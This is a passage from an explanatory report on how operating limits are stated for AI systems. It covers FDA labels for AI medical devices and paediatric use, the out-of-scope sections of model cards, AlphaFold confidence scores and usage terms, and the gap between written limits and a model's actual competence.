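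Drugs can be as hard to understand as AI devices, but they usually come with more evidence from people. Doctors often can't predict from a drug's chemistry how it will affect a new group of patients, and they prescribe off-label anyway. Because clinical trials have established safe doses, they at least know something about the risks of using the drug for a new purpose. AI devices seldom come with equivalent evidence. Kim cites a 2024 study in which only 3 percent of them disclosed a clinical trial. A doctor who can't inspect the program's reasoning depends more on knowing which patients the maker tested it on.

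### What labels say about age

Pediatric use is a good test of whether labels include that information, because a patient's age is easy to state and doctors know it. Zapotoczny and colleagues examined the 952 AI submissions in the FDA's database from 1995 to 2024 and sorted the indications by how they described age. Four submissions had no indications available, and two were for fetal health.

| Age in the indications | Submissions | Listing a registered clinical trial |
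|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 565 | 8 |
| Adults, or people aged 18 and over | 272 | 18 |
| All ages, with no specific range | 102 | 0 |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 6 |

Thirty-five submissions appear in both the second and the fourth row because their indications cover both adults and children. Only five separate products were exclusively for children, the first from 2020. None of the 42 was in ophthalmology, so a doctor who wanted to screen a diabetic teenager's eyes with AI had no product labelled for that use.

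The 565 labels that give no age limit leave it unclear whether using those devices on children is off-label, regardless of the devices' accuracy. Makers break no rule by omitting age, because the federal regulations on device labels, unlike those on drug labels, contain no instructions about age.

The 102 all-ages labels are the broadest, but none of those submissions listed a registered trial that would let a doctor check whether children took part. Devices with these labels also had the highest recall rate, 32 of 102, compared with 5 of the 42 labeled for specific ages under 18. That comparison deserves little weight because the counts for the four groups add up to at most 80, while the study reports 136 recalls in total, and it doesn't link the recalls to patients' ages.

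In an earlier audit, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the test patients. They read the approval documents of 876 devices and found 149 labelled for children. This is far more than 42, probably because they also counted labels that mention children without giving an age range. The 42 and the 102 in the later study add up to 144, which is close to 149.

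Of the 149 devices labelled for children, 28 had reported test data that included children, 22 had test data from adults only, and the documents for the other 99 didn't show whether children were included. Of the 727 devices that were labelled for adults or whose labels didn't mention children, 12 had been tested on data that included children. The label is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a device has been tested on data from children. A doctor who uses one of the 22 on a child is following the label, but without any reported evidence from children. Using one of the 12 on a child may go beyond the label, even though some evidence from children exists.

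The audit covers only what makers disclosed in the FDA's public documents. Makers of some of the 99 devices may have tested them on children and not reported it, or reported it elsewhere. But a doctor deciding whether to use one of these devices has much the same information as the researchers did. Of all 876 devices, the documents gave the ages of test patients for only 242, about 28 percent.

Policywise's *Beyond the label* (2026), by two doctors at Baylor College of Medicine and a colleague, supports requiring device makers to state an age range but warns that this could backfire. Because testing in children is expensive and the market is small, a company that must declare whether its device is for children could print "not indicated for pediatric use" and do no more. The paper calls for any such rule to come with financial incentives and easier ways to validate a device, including smaller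 samples and data from routine care.

Review times give their warning some support. In Zapotoczny and colleagues' study, devices with specific paediatric indications had a median review time of 162 days, against 134 for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the two groups differed in their medical specialties, so the paediatric label may not be the cause. In an editorial on the study, the same Baylor doctors and their colleagues inferred that reviewers may in practice expect more rigorous evidence for children (reported by Craven, 2026, in *Study*).

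### Accuracy outside the tested group

Researchers have published far more about the content of device labels than about what happens when doctors go beyond them. In one measured case, reported in Policywise, an AI program built on data from adults to assess thyroid lumps had a specificity of 36 percent in children. It would have raised a false alarm for 64 of every 100 children whose lumps were harmless. These false alarms could lead to needless biopsies, and doctors could not have learned from the program's output that an alarm was less reliable in a child than in an adult. Policywise doesn't give the program's specificity in adults, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance is due to the children's age.

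A broader 2022 review that Kim cites covered 86 AI systems for diagnosing disease from medical images. Seventy did worse on data from outside the sets used to build and validate them. The drop was 5 percent or less for about half the systems, but more than 20 percent for a few. The review doesn't measure the risk of off-label use, because external images may just come from another hospital, as when the Vienna skin-cancer model was tested on images from Barcelona. Even a clinician who follows the label exactly may therefore get worse results than the maker reported.

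None of these studies counted how often doctors use AI devices off-label. Policywise notes that off-label use of drugs and devices in general is widespread in paediatrics, where most products lack authorisation for children. AI devices are probably no exception.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA proposed better documentation in draft guidance that covers the design, development, release and maintenance of AI devices and recommends what makers should submit when they apply to sell one. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, reports that the draft also encourages clear labels that explain what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it. If makers followed this advice, doctors would have more information when a patient differs from those in the trial. But FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. Davis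 had argued a year earlier that the agency's guidance ignored off-label use and that formal rules, together with state regulation, would work better.

The FDA put the final version of the draft on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. According to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, the B-list is for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit", after the priorities on its A-list. The year appears to have ended without a final version. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

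The agency moved faster on software updates. According to the Congressional Research Service, it issued final guidance in August 2025 on plans that let a maker describe future changes to an AI device and then make them without a new submission. That September, it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of devices already in use.

Generative AI makes even a device's declared purpose hard to define. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written for an advisory committee, gives the example of a model trained to identify tumour tissue in a biopsy image, which might also work on other tissues and other kinds of image. If nobody is sure what such a model can produce, reviewers may find it hard to confirm where its intended use ends, and therefore to assign it to a risk class or decide what evidence to require. As of June 2026,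 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, a discussion paper, FDA (2026), asked for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

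## Publishing limits with the model: out-of-scope sections in model cards

A developer who puts a model online for anyone to download doesn't know who will use it or what for, whereas the maker of a medical device knows that clinicians will use it and roughly what for. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million of them in 2026 (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*). Users retrain these models on their own data, combine them and build them into products that the original developer may never hear about.

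A list of permitted uses drawn up in advance would leave out many good ones, and no regulator could review more than a small fraction of models. Developers can instead publish what they know about a model, usually in a model card, and let users, who know their own case, judge whether the model suits it.

### What the out-of-scope field was for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after a series of failures that people discovered only once the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, exposed one such failure when she found that commercial face recognition systems didn't detect her face. Someone choosing a model had no way to learn about such errors beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to publish one or two pages on each model, with test results broken down by groups such as age and sex.

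In the "Intended Use" section of a model card, developers should list the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. For out-of-scope uses, they should name any technology that people might easily confuse with the model, and related settings in which people might try it. Where possible, they should also recommend a model that would do the job better. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys and from the disclaimers in data sheets for electronic parts. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers users to a different one for colour.

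Both entries help a well-meaning user avoid a mistake. Later versions of the field also cover users who mean harm. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes "potential misuse cases" under the same heading, so a developer may now list misuses alongside tasks the model can't do.

Data sets have their own document, the datasheet, which can include recommended uses. The datasheet matters here because restrictions on the data may carry over to the model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes models trained on hospital notes. Researchers may use the notes only under the database's access rules, and any models the team releases will have to follow those rules too.

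### Limits, disclaimers and prohibitions

Developers' statements about scope fall into three kinds. A testable limit describes the inputs or patients that the model suits. A disclaimer describes the status of the whole model, such as being for research only. A prohibition rules out a purpose, such as surveillance.

Specialist models provide examples of each. *SMART*, a proposed documentation template for clinical AI, includes a sample card for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) over the next 12 months. *QoQ-Med* (2025) presents a model that interprets medical images, heart recordings and clinical text together. Its developers show a warning to anyone who downloads it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a Jigsaw program that scores online comments for toxicity. The speech and image examples below come from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang,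 Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which collected typical sentences from thousands of cards.

| Model | What the developer states | Kind | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD risk | For hospital outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis | Testable limit | The patient's age, diagnosis and clinic |
| Speech recognition | Audio must have a sampling rate of 16 kHz | Testable limit | The properties of the file |
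| QoQ-Med | Not suitable for real clinical use before extensive testing, such as human trials | Disclaimer | Whether anyone has run the trials |
| Clinical text models | For research and auditing; no clinical decisions without validation, approval and compliance review | Disclaimer | Whether the reviews have taken place |
| Comment toxicity | Not for fully automated moderation | Prohibition | Whether a person reviews the decisions |
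| Image generation | Not for deliberately making images that create hostile environments | Prohibition | The user's own purpose |

Only the testable limits help a user decide whether to rely on a model in a particular case. A doctor can see that a 35-year-old falls outside the COPD model's limits. The sample card also gives the diagnosis as a code in a standard health-record format, so hospital software could select the right patients, much as a chemistry program checks a molecule against an applicability domain. QoQ-Med's disclaimer rules out hospital use for now, but it applies equally to every patient, so it wouldn't help a doctor in a trial of the model decide which results to trust.

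Users can check whether a prohibition covers their planned use, but they may learn nothing from it about how accurate the model would be. For example, a developer might forbid surveillance because the model would be good at it.

Some out-of-scope statements are hard to classify as either prohibitions or technical limits. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, and described it as unsuitable for detecting emotion. They give a technical reason for what looks like a prohibition, which is that the people who labelled the training photographs went by physical appearance and not by what the person pictured felt. A shop that wanted to measure customer satisfaction could infer from this that the program was unsuitable, even though the card doesn't mention that use.

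The test results on a card can show further limits. The smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it might not suit a diverse audience. Such limits can change between versions. The first version of the toxicity program performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth did much better. A warning written for the first version would have misled users of the fifth.

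Even a precise limit can be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they also recommend outside audits. Liang and colleagues point out that Hugging Face cards do not go through peer review. By contrast, the FDA reviews a new device's indications before the maker can sell it.

### How many cards state limits

Liang and colleagues carried out the first large audit of model cards, using data from October 2022. Of 74,970 models on Hugging Face, 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. Using a keyword search, they found that 74.3 percent of the cards described the training but only 17.4 percent described limitations. The share describing limitations was falling by roughly 0.3 percentage points a week. Of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 8.1 percent mentioned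 misuse or out-of-scope use.

More models have cards now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the share at 67 percent and the median card length at about 238 words. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) found nearly the same share in a December 2025 count, with 753,881 of 2,305,649 models (about 33 percent) lacking a card.

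Recent audits looked for different things in different samples, so it is harder to tell whether the cards have become more informative about limits. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 cards on 11 topics. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded general-purpose models whose developers release the trained weights but not the data or code. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, read a small sample of popular cards as part of a study of what makes models popular.

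| Audit | Sample | What the researchers looked for | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations | 17.4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
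| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-related content | 75.2% |

The two large samples, almost four years apart, give nearly the same low figure. The higher figures come from small samples or samples of popular models and, in the last two rows, from broader definitions. The figures suggest that a reader will probably find some statement of limits for a well-known model but not for an obscure one.

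Erfan and colleagues also report that no model had a statement of intended use, but Wu and colleagues easily found such statements in model cards. The program that Erfan and colleagues used to convert each card into fixed fields evidently failed to recognise them. One likely reason is that developers give the section so many names. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings. A person can find the limits despite this, but software that had to choose a model, or block an unsuitable one, could not rely on doing so.

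A repository can avoid the problem by requiring a standard format. *MHub.ai* (2026) describes a collection of medical imaging models, each with a machine-readable file in the same format. Users can search, for example, for models that take a CT scan and outline the upper lobe of the left lung. Such a search covers only the type of scan and the part of the body, but it excludes some unsuitable models before anyone runs them.

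Many of the statements that do exist are vague. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Chae and colleagues criticize warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that don't describe the developer's tests, the failures observed or the conditions that make those failures more likely. Liang and colleagues' collection includes a warning that a model "may not generalize well for all use cases", which is true of every model.

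It is unclear whether more popular models have better cards. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four-fifths and found that the popular ones had cards about twice as long. When ranked by downloads, the median lengths were 451 words and roughly 230 to 240 words. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords, but they studied only the top 500 models, where even the least popular has many users. The extra words in long cards may also be code examples. The developer mattered more in Chae's sample, with Meta and Google writing much more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team.

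### Whether documentation changes what people do

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of cards directly. One of them, an employee of Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes and ran to almost 600 words on average. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

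effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in other models).

In the first batch (26 models), downloads rose by 2.2 percent with new cards and 2.4 percent without, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second (16 models), downloads rose by 29 percent with new cards, while the comparison group did not change significantly. American Thanksgiving fell in the period after the first batch and may have hidden an effect, but with so few models, the second result could also be due to chance.

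Download counts are a poor measure of whether people respect a model's limits. If an out-of-scope section works, some readers will decide not to download the model. A rise in downloads could come from either suitable or unsuitable users.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closer to testing the limits themselves. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a warning when the item was of a type the AI handled badly. One such type was hotel reviews under 50 words, much like Mitchell and colleagues' example of a limit on text length. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones.

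In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The difference was not significant for satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90 percent right. The warnings did not produce a significant overall gain over the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks.

The details suggest that a stated limit helps most when the user has some other way to get the answer. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on two similar woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they trusted its mistakes. Those who also saw the warning avoided this, since they could look at the bird and decide for themselves. On short reviews the warning made no significant difference, probably because people who knew that the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell a fake review from a real one.

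These were also much easier conditions than a model card offers. The warning appeared beside the item it applied to, and the software had already identified the item as difficult. The reader of a card has to remember the limit, perhaps months later, and recognise a case it applies to. That reader may not even be the person who uses the finished product.

Information about failures can also make people rely less on a system without teaching them when to trust it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, 2024) reports an experiment with 234 participants in which people critically examined an AI system's performance before relying on it. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust the system, but they simply relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. Better presentation may at least help readers understand a card, though they may still not keep to the limits it states. *MetaGAI*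 (2026) cites a 2022 study in which interactive cards improved users' understanding of how a model behaves.

### Whom a disclaimer protects

A disclaimer takes little effort to write and lets the developer blame the user if something goes wrong. Liang and colleagues' figures give some support to the suspicion that developers add disclaimers to protect themselves. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6 percent of all the limitations sections the study analysed, but in 89.2 percent of those for the 100 most popular models, only 39 of which had such a section. The share mentioning limits in the training data differed much less, at 30.1 and 51.4 percent. Developers with the most users, and perhaps the most to lose, were thus especially likely to include a disclaimer when they wrote a limitations section. One typical disclaimer makes third parties responsible for reducing any risks from their use of the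 model.

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a formal "scope" entry for such statements, covering known problems that the producer doesn't intend to fix or can't fix. In its example, the developer of a language model declares that the model has no protections and that prompt injections (inputs written to override its instructions) are out of scope. People who discover such a hazard would then know that the developer doesn't regard it as a fault to correct.

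The defence of disclaimers is that they are often all a developer can honestly write. Without trials in patients, QoQ-Med's developers had no basis for saying which patients it was safe for. A statement that a model has no protections is also useful to a company about to connect it to customers' email. A disclaimer may not shield the developer much, either. Chae and colleagues argue that a card can inform people but can't settle who is responsible for what, which is one reason some developers add licences that restrict use.

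Clinicians may want more documentation for their own protection. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study of AI in hospitals, recommends a mandatory, standardised document like the leaflet that comes with a medicine. It warns that without clear documentation, users may refuse to work with AI for fear of liability.

This defence holds when nobody has tested the model in practice, but not when the developer knows more than they have disclosed in the disclaimer. If the test data contained only adults, the developer can write "not evaluated on children", which is as short as "not for clinical use" and which a doctor can act on. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes a template that makes the purpose specific too. In its "clinical boundary" section, the developer names the kind of user, the decision that the model supports and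 the human check that must follow. For example, a developer could state that a model suggests billing codes and that a trained coder must sign off each one, and a hospital could then check whether its coders do so.

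## Advising scientists: usage guidance for protein structure predictors

A biologist who uses a protein structure predictor gets more help than the reader of a model card, because each part of each prediction comes with a confidence score. The best-known predictor, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, Europe's public institute for biological data, offer more than 200 million of these predicted structures in the AlphaFold Database. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 4.5 million people have used the database's website.

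Most of what the makers of protein structure predictors tell scientists about reliability is advice. The argument for advice is that scientists use the same structure for different purposes, and a rough structure that is useless for designing a drug may be good enough for planning an experiment. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) treats a low-confidence prediction as a possible starting hypothesis, to be checked against independent experimental data. A fixed confidence cutoff would discard such hypotheses along with the errors.

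### Subjects, scores and purposes

Some of the advice concerns tasks that AlphaFold does badly for any protein, such as predicting the effects of point mutations. A point mutation replaces one amino acid in the chain with another, and some of these changes stop the protein from folding. AlphaFold returns a folded structure anyway, as EMBL-EBI staff explain in FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions*. *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* attributes this to the lack of a database of structure-disrupting mutations from which the program could have learned. The main test of AlphaFold 2, a blind prediction contest called CASP14, couldn't expose the problem. It used only evolved proteins, according to University of Virginia Research Computing's *Limitations*, and evolution tends to remove changes that wreck a structure. EMBL-EBI's training guide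 describes a separate program for mutations, AlphaMissense. EMBL-EBI notes that it labels a variant ambiguous when it can't classify it precisely enough.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* lists the model's weak points. The model predicts one static structure, although many proteins change shape. Cereblon, for example, is open when unbound and closed when bound to a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. It does worse on proteins with no known close relatives, and on one benchmark it got the handedness of small molecules wrong 4.4 percent of the time. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* explains that the model's public website can't place water molecules or hydrogen atoms and doesn't account for the cell membrane. Some users report working around the lack of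 a membrane by adding 50 to 100 fatty acid molecules to the input.

Biologists can check most of these limits before they run a prediction, but for the rest they need the confidence scores that come with it. The pLDDT score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the predicted structure around each amino acid would match an experimental one. According to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a score above 90 typically means that the backbone and side chains are both accurate, a score above 70 usually means that the backbone is, and a score below 50 means either that the region has no fixed shape or that AlphaFold lacks information about it. The predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates whether the protein's domains (its compact units) are in the right positions relative to each other, which pLDDT does not measure, so EMBL-EBI advises users to read the two together.

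The database colours every structure by pLDDT and includes a PAE plot. The warning therefore appears on the part of the protein it applies to, much as Cabrera and colleagues put their warnings beside the difficult birds. The score is the model's estimate of its own error, whereas a chemist's applicability domain measures distance from the training data.

The confidence estimate is a very good test of whether a sequence is a real protein. In *Testing the reliability of AI-generated protein structures*, Xu and Salzberg (2026) made up realistic but false protein sequences and found that about 1 in 435 scored 70 or more. At that rate, a scan of 100,000 false sequences would produce about 230 false alarms. Some high-scoring stretches of the human genome that looked like errors turned out to be remnants of genes that nobody had catalogued.

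The scores are less reliable for how the parts of a protein are arranged. One of them, pTM, rates the whole structure from 0 to 1. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* cites one group that looked at models with a pTM above 0.8 and found that up to a third had domains facing the wrong way.

A predictor can also give a high score to a shape that the protein takes only under certain conditions. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape until it binds a partner, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the bound shape with high confidence. The bound structure was in its training set.

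Low scores also need care, because AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts helices in regions that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 shows such regions as loose ribbons, which experienced users recognise at a glance, but a false helix looks like ordinary protein. Its pLDDT is usually well below 50, so users can identify it by its score.

One of the numbers is easy to misread. AlphaFold Server returns five structures for each job and, as EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* sets out, ranks them by

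0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash.

Here ipTM is a score for the surfaces where molecules meet, disorder is the fraction of the structure without a fixed shape, and clash is 1 if a great many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In EMBL-EBI's example, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and there is no clash, which gives a total of 1.00. The disorder term, included to discourage invented helices, contributes 0.09 of that total. A total of 1.00 does not mean near-certainty, and EMBL-EBI tells people to use the figure only for ranking.

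The remaining advice concerns what the predictors may be used for. EMBL-EBI's training guide, *AlphaFold*, warns that the program is not intended, validated or approved for clinical use. The documentation for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repeats this warning, restricts the output to "theoretical modeling only" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the program suits their purpose. On a model card, this would count as a disclaimer. The company is stricter about AlphaGenome, its model for interpreting DNA. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* prohibit clinical use outright.

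Other limits on what these tools may be used for have little to do with accuracy. Researchers who want AlphaFold 3's weights, the trained numbers the code needs to work, must fill in a request form from Google DeepMind. Only non-commercial organisations qualify, and they may not use the output to train a similar model. Each weights file carries an identifier tied to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded what to monitor compliance.

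### Placing a drug in a predicted pocket

Suppose a biologist wants to know how a candidate drug fits into a pocket of a protein whose structure nobody has determined by experiment. The usual method is docking, in which a program tries the drug in many positions and scores each fit. The first thing to check is the terms of use, because they depend on where the structure came from.

| Source of the structure | Commercial use | Docking |
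|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Database | Allowed, with attribution | Allowed |
| AlphaFold Server | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AlphaFold 3 on the user's own computer | Forbidden | Unclear |

So a drug company may dock to a structure from the database, but a student may not dock to one from the Server. The last entry in the table is unclear because the Server's terms name two docking programs, Glide and AutoDock, while the terms for the downloadable version don't mention docking. SuhasSrinivasan (2024), in *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, asked the developers about this on GitHub. A second user asked the same thing four weeks later, and a developer replied that the team needed to consult its lawyers.

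The biologist could avoid docking by having AlphaFold 3 predict the protein and the drug together. But the Server accepts only a fixed list of biologically common molecules, and a new drug is unlikely to be on it. The downloadable version accepts more molecules.

Other limits concern subject matter. If the protein carries a mutation, the model may still show the normal protein's shape. If the pocket forms only where two proteins meet, a database entry for a single chain will lack half of it. The pocket may also open or close when a drug binds, as cereblon does, and neither score would reveal this. The biologist would have to look for experiments on the protein or a close relative. Since October 2026, the database has linked individual amino acids to papers about their interactions and known mutations, which helps with that search.

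Then the biologist reads the scores, of which only those around the pocket matter much. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025) stresses that drug design requires high confidence in the positions of the active-site amino acids. An average over the whole protein can hide low scores around the pocket. If 15 amino acids there score 60 and the other 285 score 95, the average is 93. A score of 70 around the pocket isn't really enough either, because it indicates only a correct backbone, and a drug mostly touches side chains. If the pocket lies between two domains, the biologist also needs a low PAE between them.

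A structure can pass all these checks and still give a wrong docking result. *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* includes a case in which AlphaFold predicted the pocket very accurately, but the docking program put the drug completely outside it. A reviewer of the paper suspected that the cause was a slightly displaced tryptophan side chain, which would have collided with the drug if the drug had been placed correctly. The guidance gives no pLDDT above which docking is safe, and probably couldn't, because the score estimates agreement with an experimental structure, and a displacement too small to affect that agreement much can still block a drug. Removing low-confidence regions and letting the side chains move during docking can help.

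When scientists predict a complex directly, the problem becomes whether the scores for the interface are reliable. The American Peptide Society's *Docking Bias* describes a test in which Lindsey Guan and Amy Keating of MIT ran five predictors, including AlphaFold 3 and the open model Boltz-1, on 509 complexes of a protein with a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). Confidence correlated well with prediction quality, at above 0.7. But every program also made confident errors, placing the peptide in the wrong pocket or the wrong way round, and AlphaFold 3's advantage in the most precise cases shrank on truly new targets.

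Protein designers use the same kind of confidence score, from AlphaFold or newer programs such as Boltz-2, to choose which candidates to make. *Overconfident*, an analysis by the company A-Alpha Bio, found that the scores remove many candidates that don't bind but can't reliably rank the rest by how tightly they bind. Both results concern proteins and peptides. For small-molecule drugs, Drug Discovery News reports that AlphaFold 3 beats traditional docking when the protein keeps its shape but struggles with large changes in shape. *Dynamic Protein Structure Paradox* (2026) states more generally that confidence scores are not calibrated for free energy, the quantity that determines how tightly a drug binds.

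The guidance can help the biologist decide when to give up on a structure, but only a laboratory test can show whether the drug binds. The predicted structures may still be worth using to choose which molecules to test. Valence Labs' *AlphaFold2 structures template ligand discovery* summarises a study that docked large libraries of molecules to AlphaFold 2 models and to experimental structures, then compared how many of the chosen molecules worked in the laboratory. It argues that the models can be very useful for finding new drugs even if they do worse at reproducing known results.

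### What published studies do

There seems to be no survey of how many papers follow this advice, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The reporting rules are the easiest to check. Australian Structural Biology Computing asks researchers to label AlphaFold models as models and to show the pLDDT colours, the PAE plot and the overall scores, because a structure shown without them can look more certain than it is.

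*Optimizing spatial organization of FtsZ rings for large-scale constriction in synthetic cells* (2026) does much of this for a complex of two bacterial proteins. The researchers retrieved five predictions with both scores and explained the colours. However, they name the AlphaFold Database as the source of their AlphaFold 3 models, while the AlphaFold Server is the service that returns five predictions for a submitted complex. If this is a mistake, it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the models, because the two services have different terms.

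Researchers seem more willing to cross the limit on mutations. *Evaluation of Myocilin Variant Protein Structures Modeled by AlphaFold2* modelled 12 variants of a protein linked to glaucoma. As expected from the guidance, the structures all closely resembled the normal protein, although another program had classed the mutations in the protein's main domain as probably or possibly damaging. The team then docked molecules to the models. The molecules settled in different places on different variants, and the team suggested that the variants might therefore differ in shape. They concede that nobody has reported where these molecules bind. Small errors in side chains could produce the same scatter, as the misplaced drug in the earlier example suggests, so the docking adds little evidence about the mutations.

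Scientists may be tempted to use structure predictors to study mutations because there are far too many to test by experiment. *GTExome* puts the number of possible single-letter DNA changes that alter one amino acid in a human protein at over 71 million, and notes that only 17 percent of normal human proteins have an experimental structure. It also cites an analysis of three proteins, each with a mutation known to disrupt its structure, in which AlphaFold missed the change every time.

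A better response to a limit is to measure it. *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* did so for a group of inherited muscle disorders. The researchers chose variants whose effects doctors and experimenters had already established. They then looked for disruption near each mutation in structures from ColabFold, a program derived from AlphaFold 2, and found no statistically significant signal.

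### When an experiment catches the error

Structural biology can live with this mixed record because an experiment usually stands between a prediction and any harm. Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong and d the share of those errors that someone catches later. If a caught error costs L and an uncaught one costs H, the average cost of a prediction is

e × (d × L + (1 − d) × H).

When a drug designer docks compounds to an inaccurate predicted structure, the chemist makes a compound that doesn't bind, and a laboratory test reveals the failure. L is the price of the compound and the test, which the laboratory that ignored the advice pays, and d is close to 1. Even a high error rate is tolerable in this case, because most candidate drugs fail anyway.

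The same formula gives a very different result for a screening program. In its trial, IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 patients with diabetic eye disease. A patient with a negative result may have no further test until the next screening, so d is low, and H is damage to their sight. An automated car has even less protection against errors, because no one can later correct a misjudged gap on a motorway, and some of the people the car endangers never chose to rely on it.

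Experiments don't catch every kind of error in biology either. If a bad model makes a good drug appear not to fit, nobody makes the compound or learns of the mistake. The loss is a missed opportunity, which is one reason it attracts little attention.

Advice also works only if the reader can use it. *Rethinking bioinformatics expertise in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the scientific value of AlphaFold 3's output depends entirely on the expertise of the person interpreting it, and many of the database's millions of users had little previous contact with protein structures. Laboratory tests can catch a novice's mistake in docking a drug, but they don't protect a patient if a doctor takes a predicted structure as evidence that a mutation is harmless, because a diagnosis doesn't have to be followed by an experiment. The myocilin team proposed AlphaFold 2 modelling, combined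 with simulation, as a new way to evaluate whether gene variants cause disease. A clinic that adopted this method without testing it would be going against AlphaFold's guidance on both mutations and clinical use.

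## Whether limits written in human terms match where a model works

People write operating limits in terms they already use, such as motorways, heavy rain or adults with diabetes. A trained model may still fail on cases that these limits allow and succeed on cases that they rule out. People disagree about how large this mismatch can be, and whether it matters if the limits are cautious.

### Permitted failures and forbidden successes

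Let D be a model's declared region and C its competence region. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define competence for a single input. A model f̂ is competent on an input x if

E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ,

where f(x) is the right answer, E measures the error and δ is the chosen tolerance. If the model estimates the distance to a runway, δ might be ten metres. If it only chooses between categories, it is competent when it chooses the right one. The error counts as infinite when the right answer isn't among the model's possible outputs, so the Korean skin classifier is incompetent on contact dermatitis at any tolerance. During use, nobody knows the right answer. Rajendran and LeVine therefore let the user set a second threshold, for how probable it must be that the error is below δ.

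Written limits can fail to match where a model works in two ways. They can allow an input that the model handles incorrectly, which is a permitted failure, or exclude one that it would handle correctly, which is a forbidden success. If a model receives 10,000 cases and 8,000 satisfy the written conditions, any permitted failures are among those 8,000 and any forbidden successes are among the other 2,000.

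| | Model succeeds | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the written limits | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Outside the written limits | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

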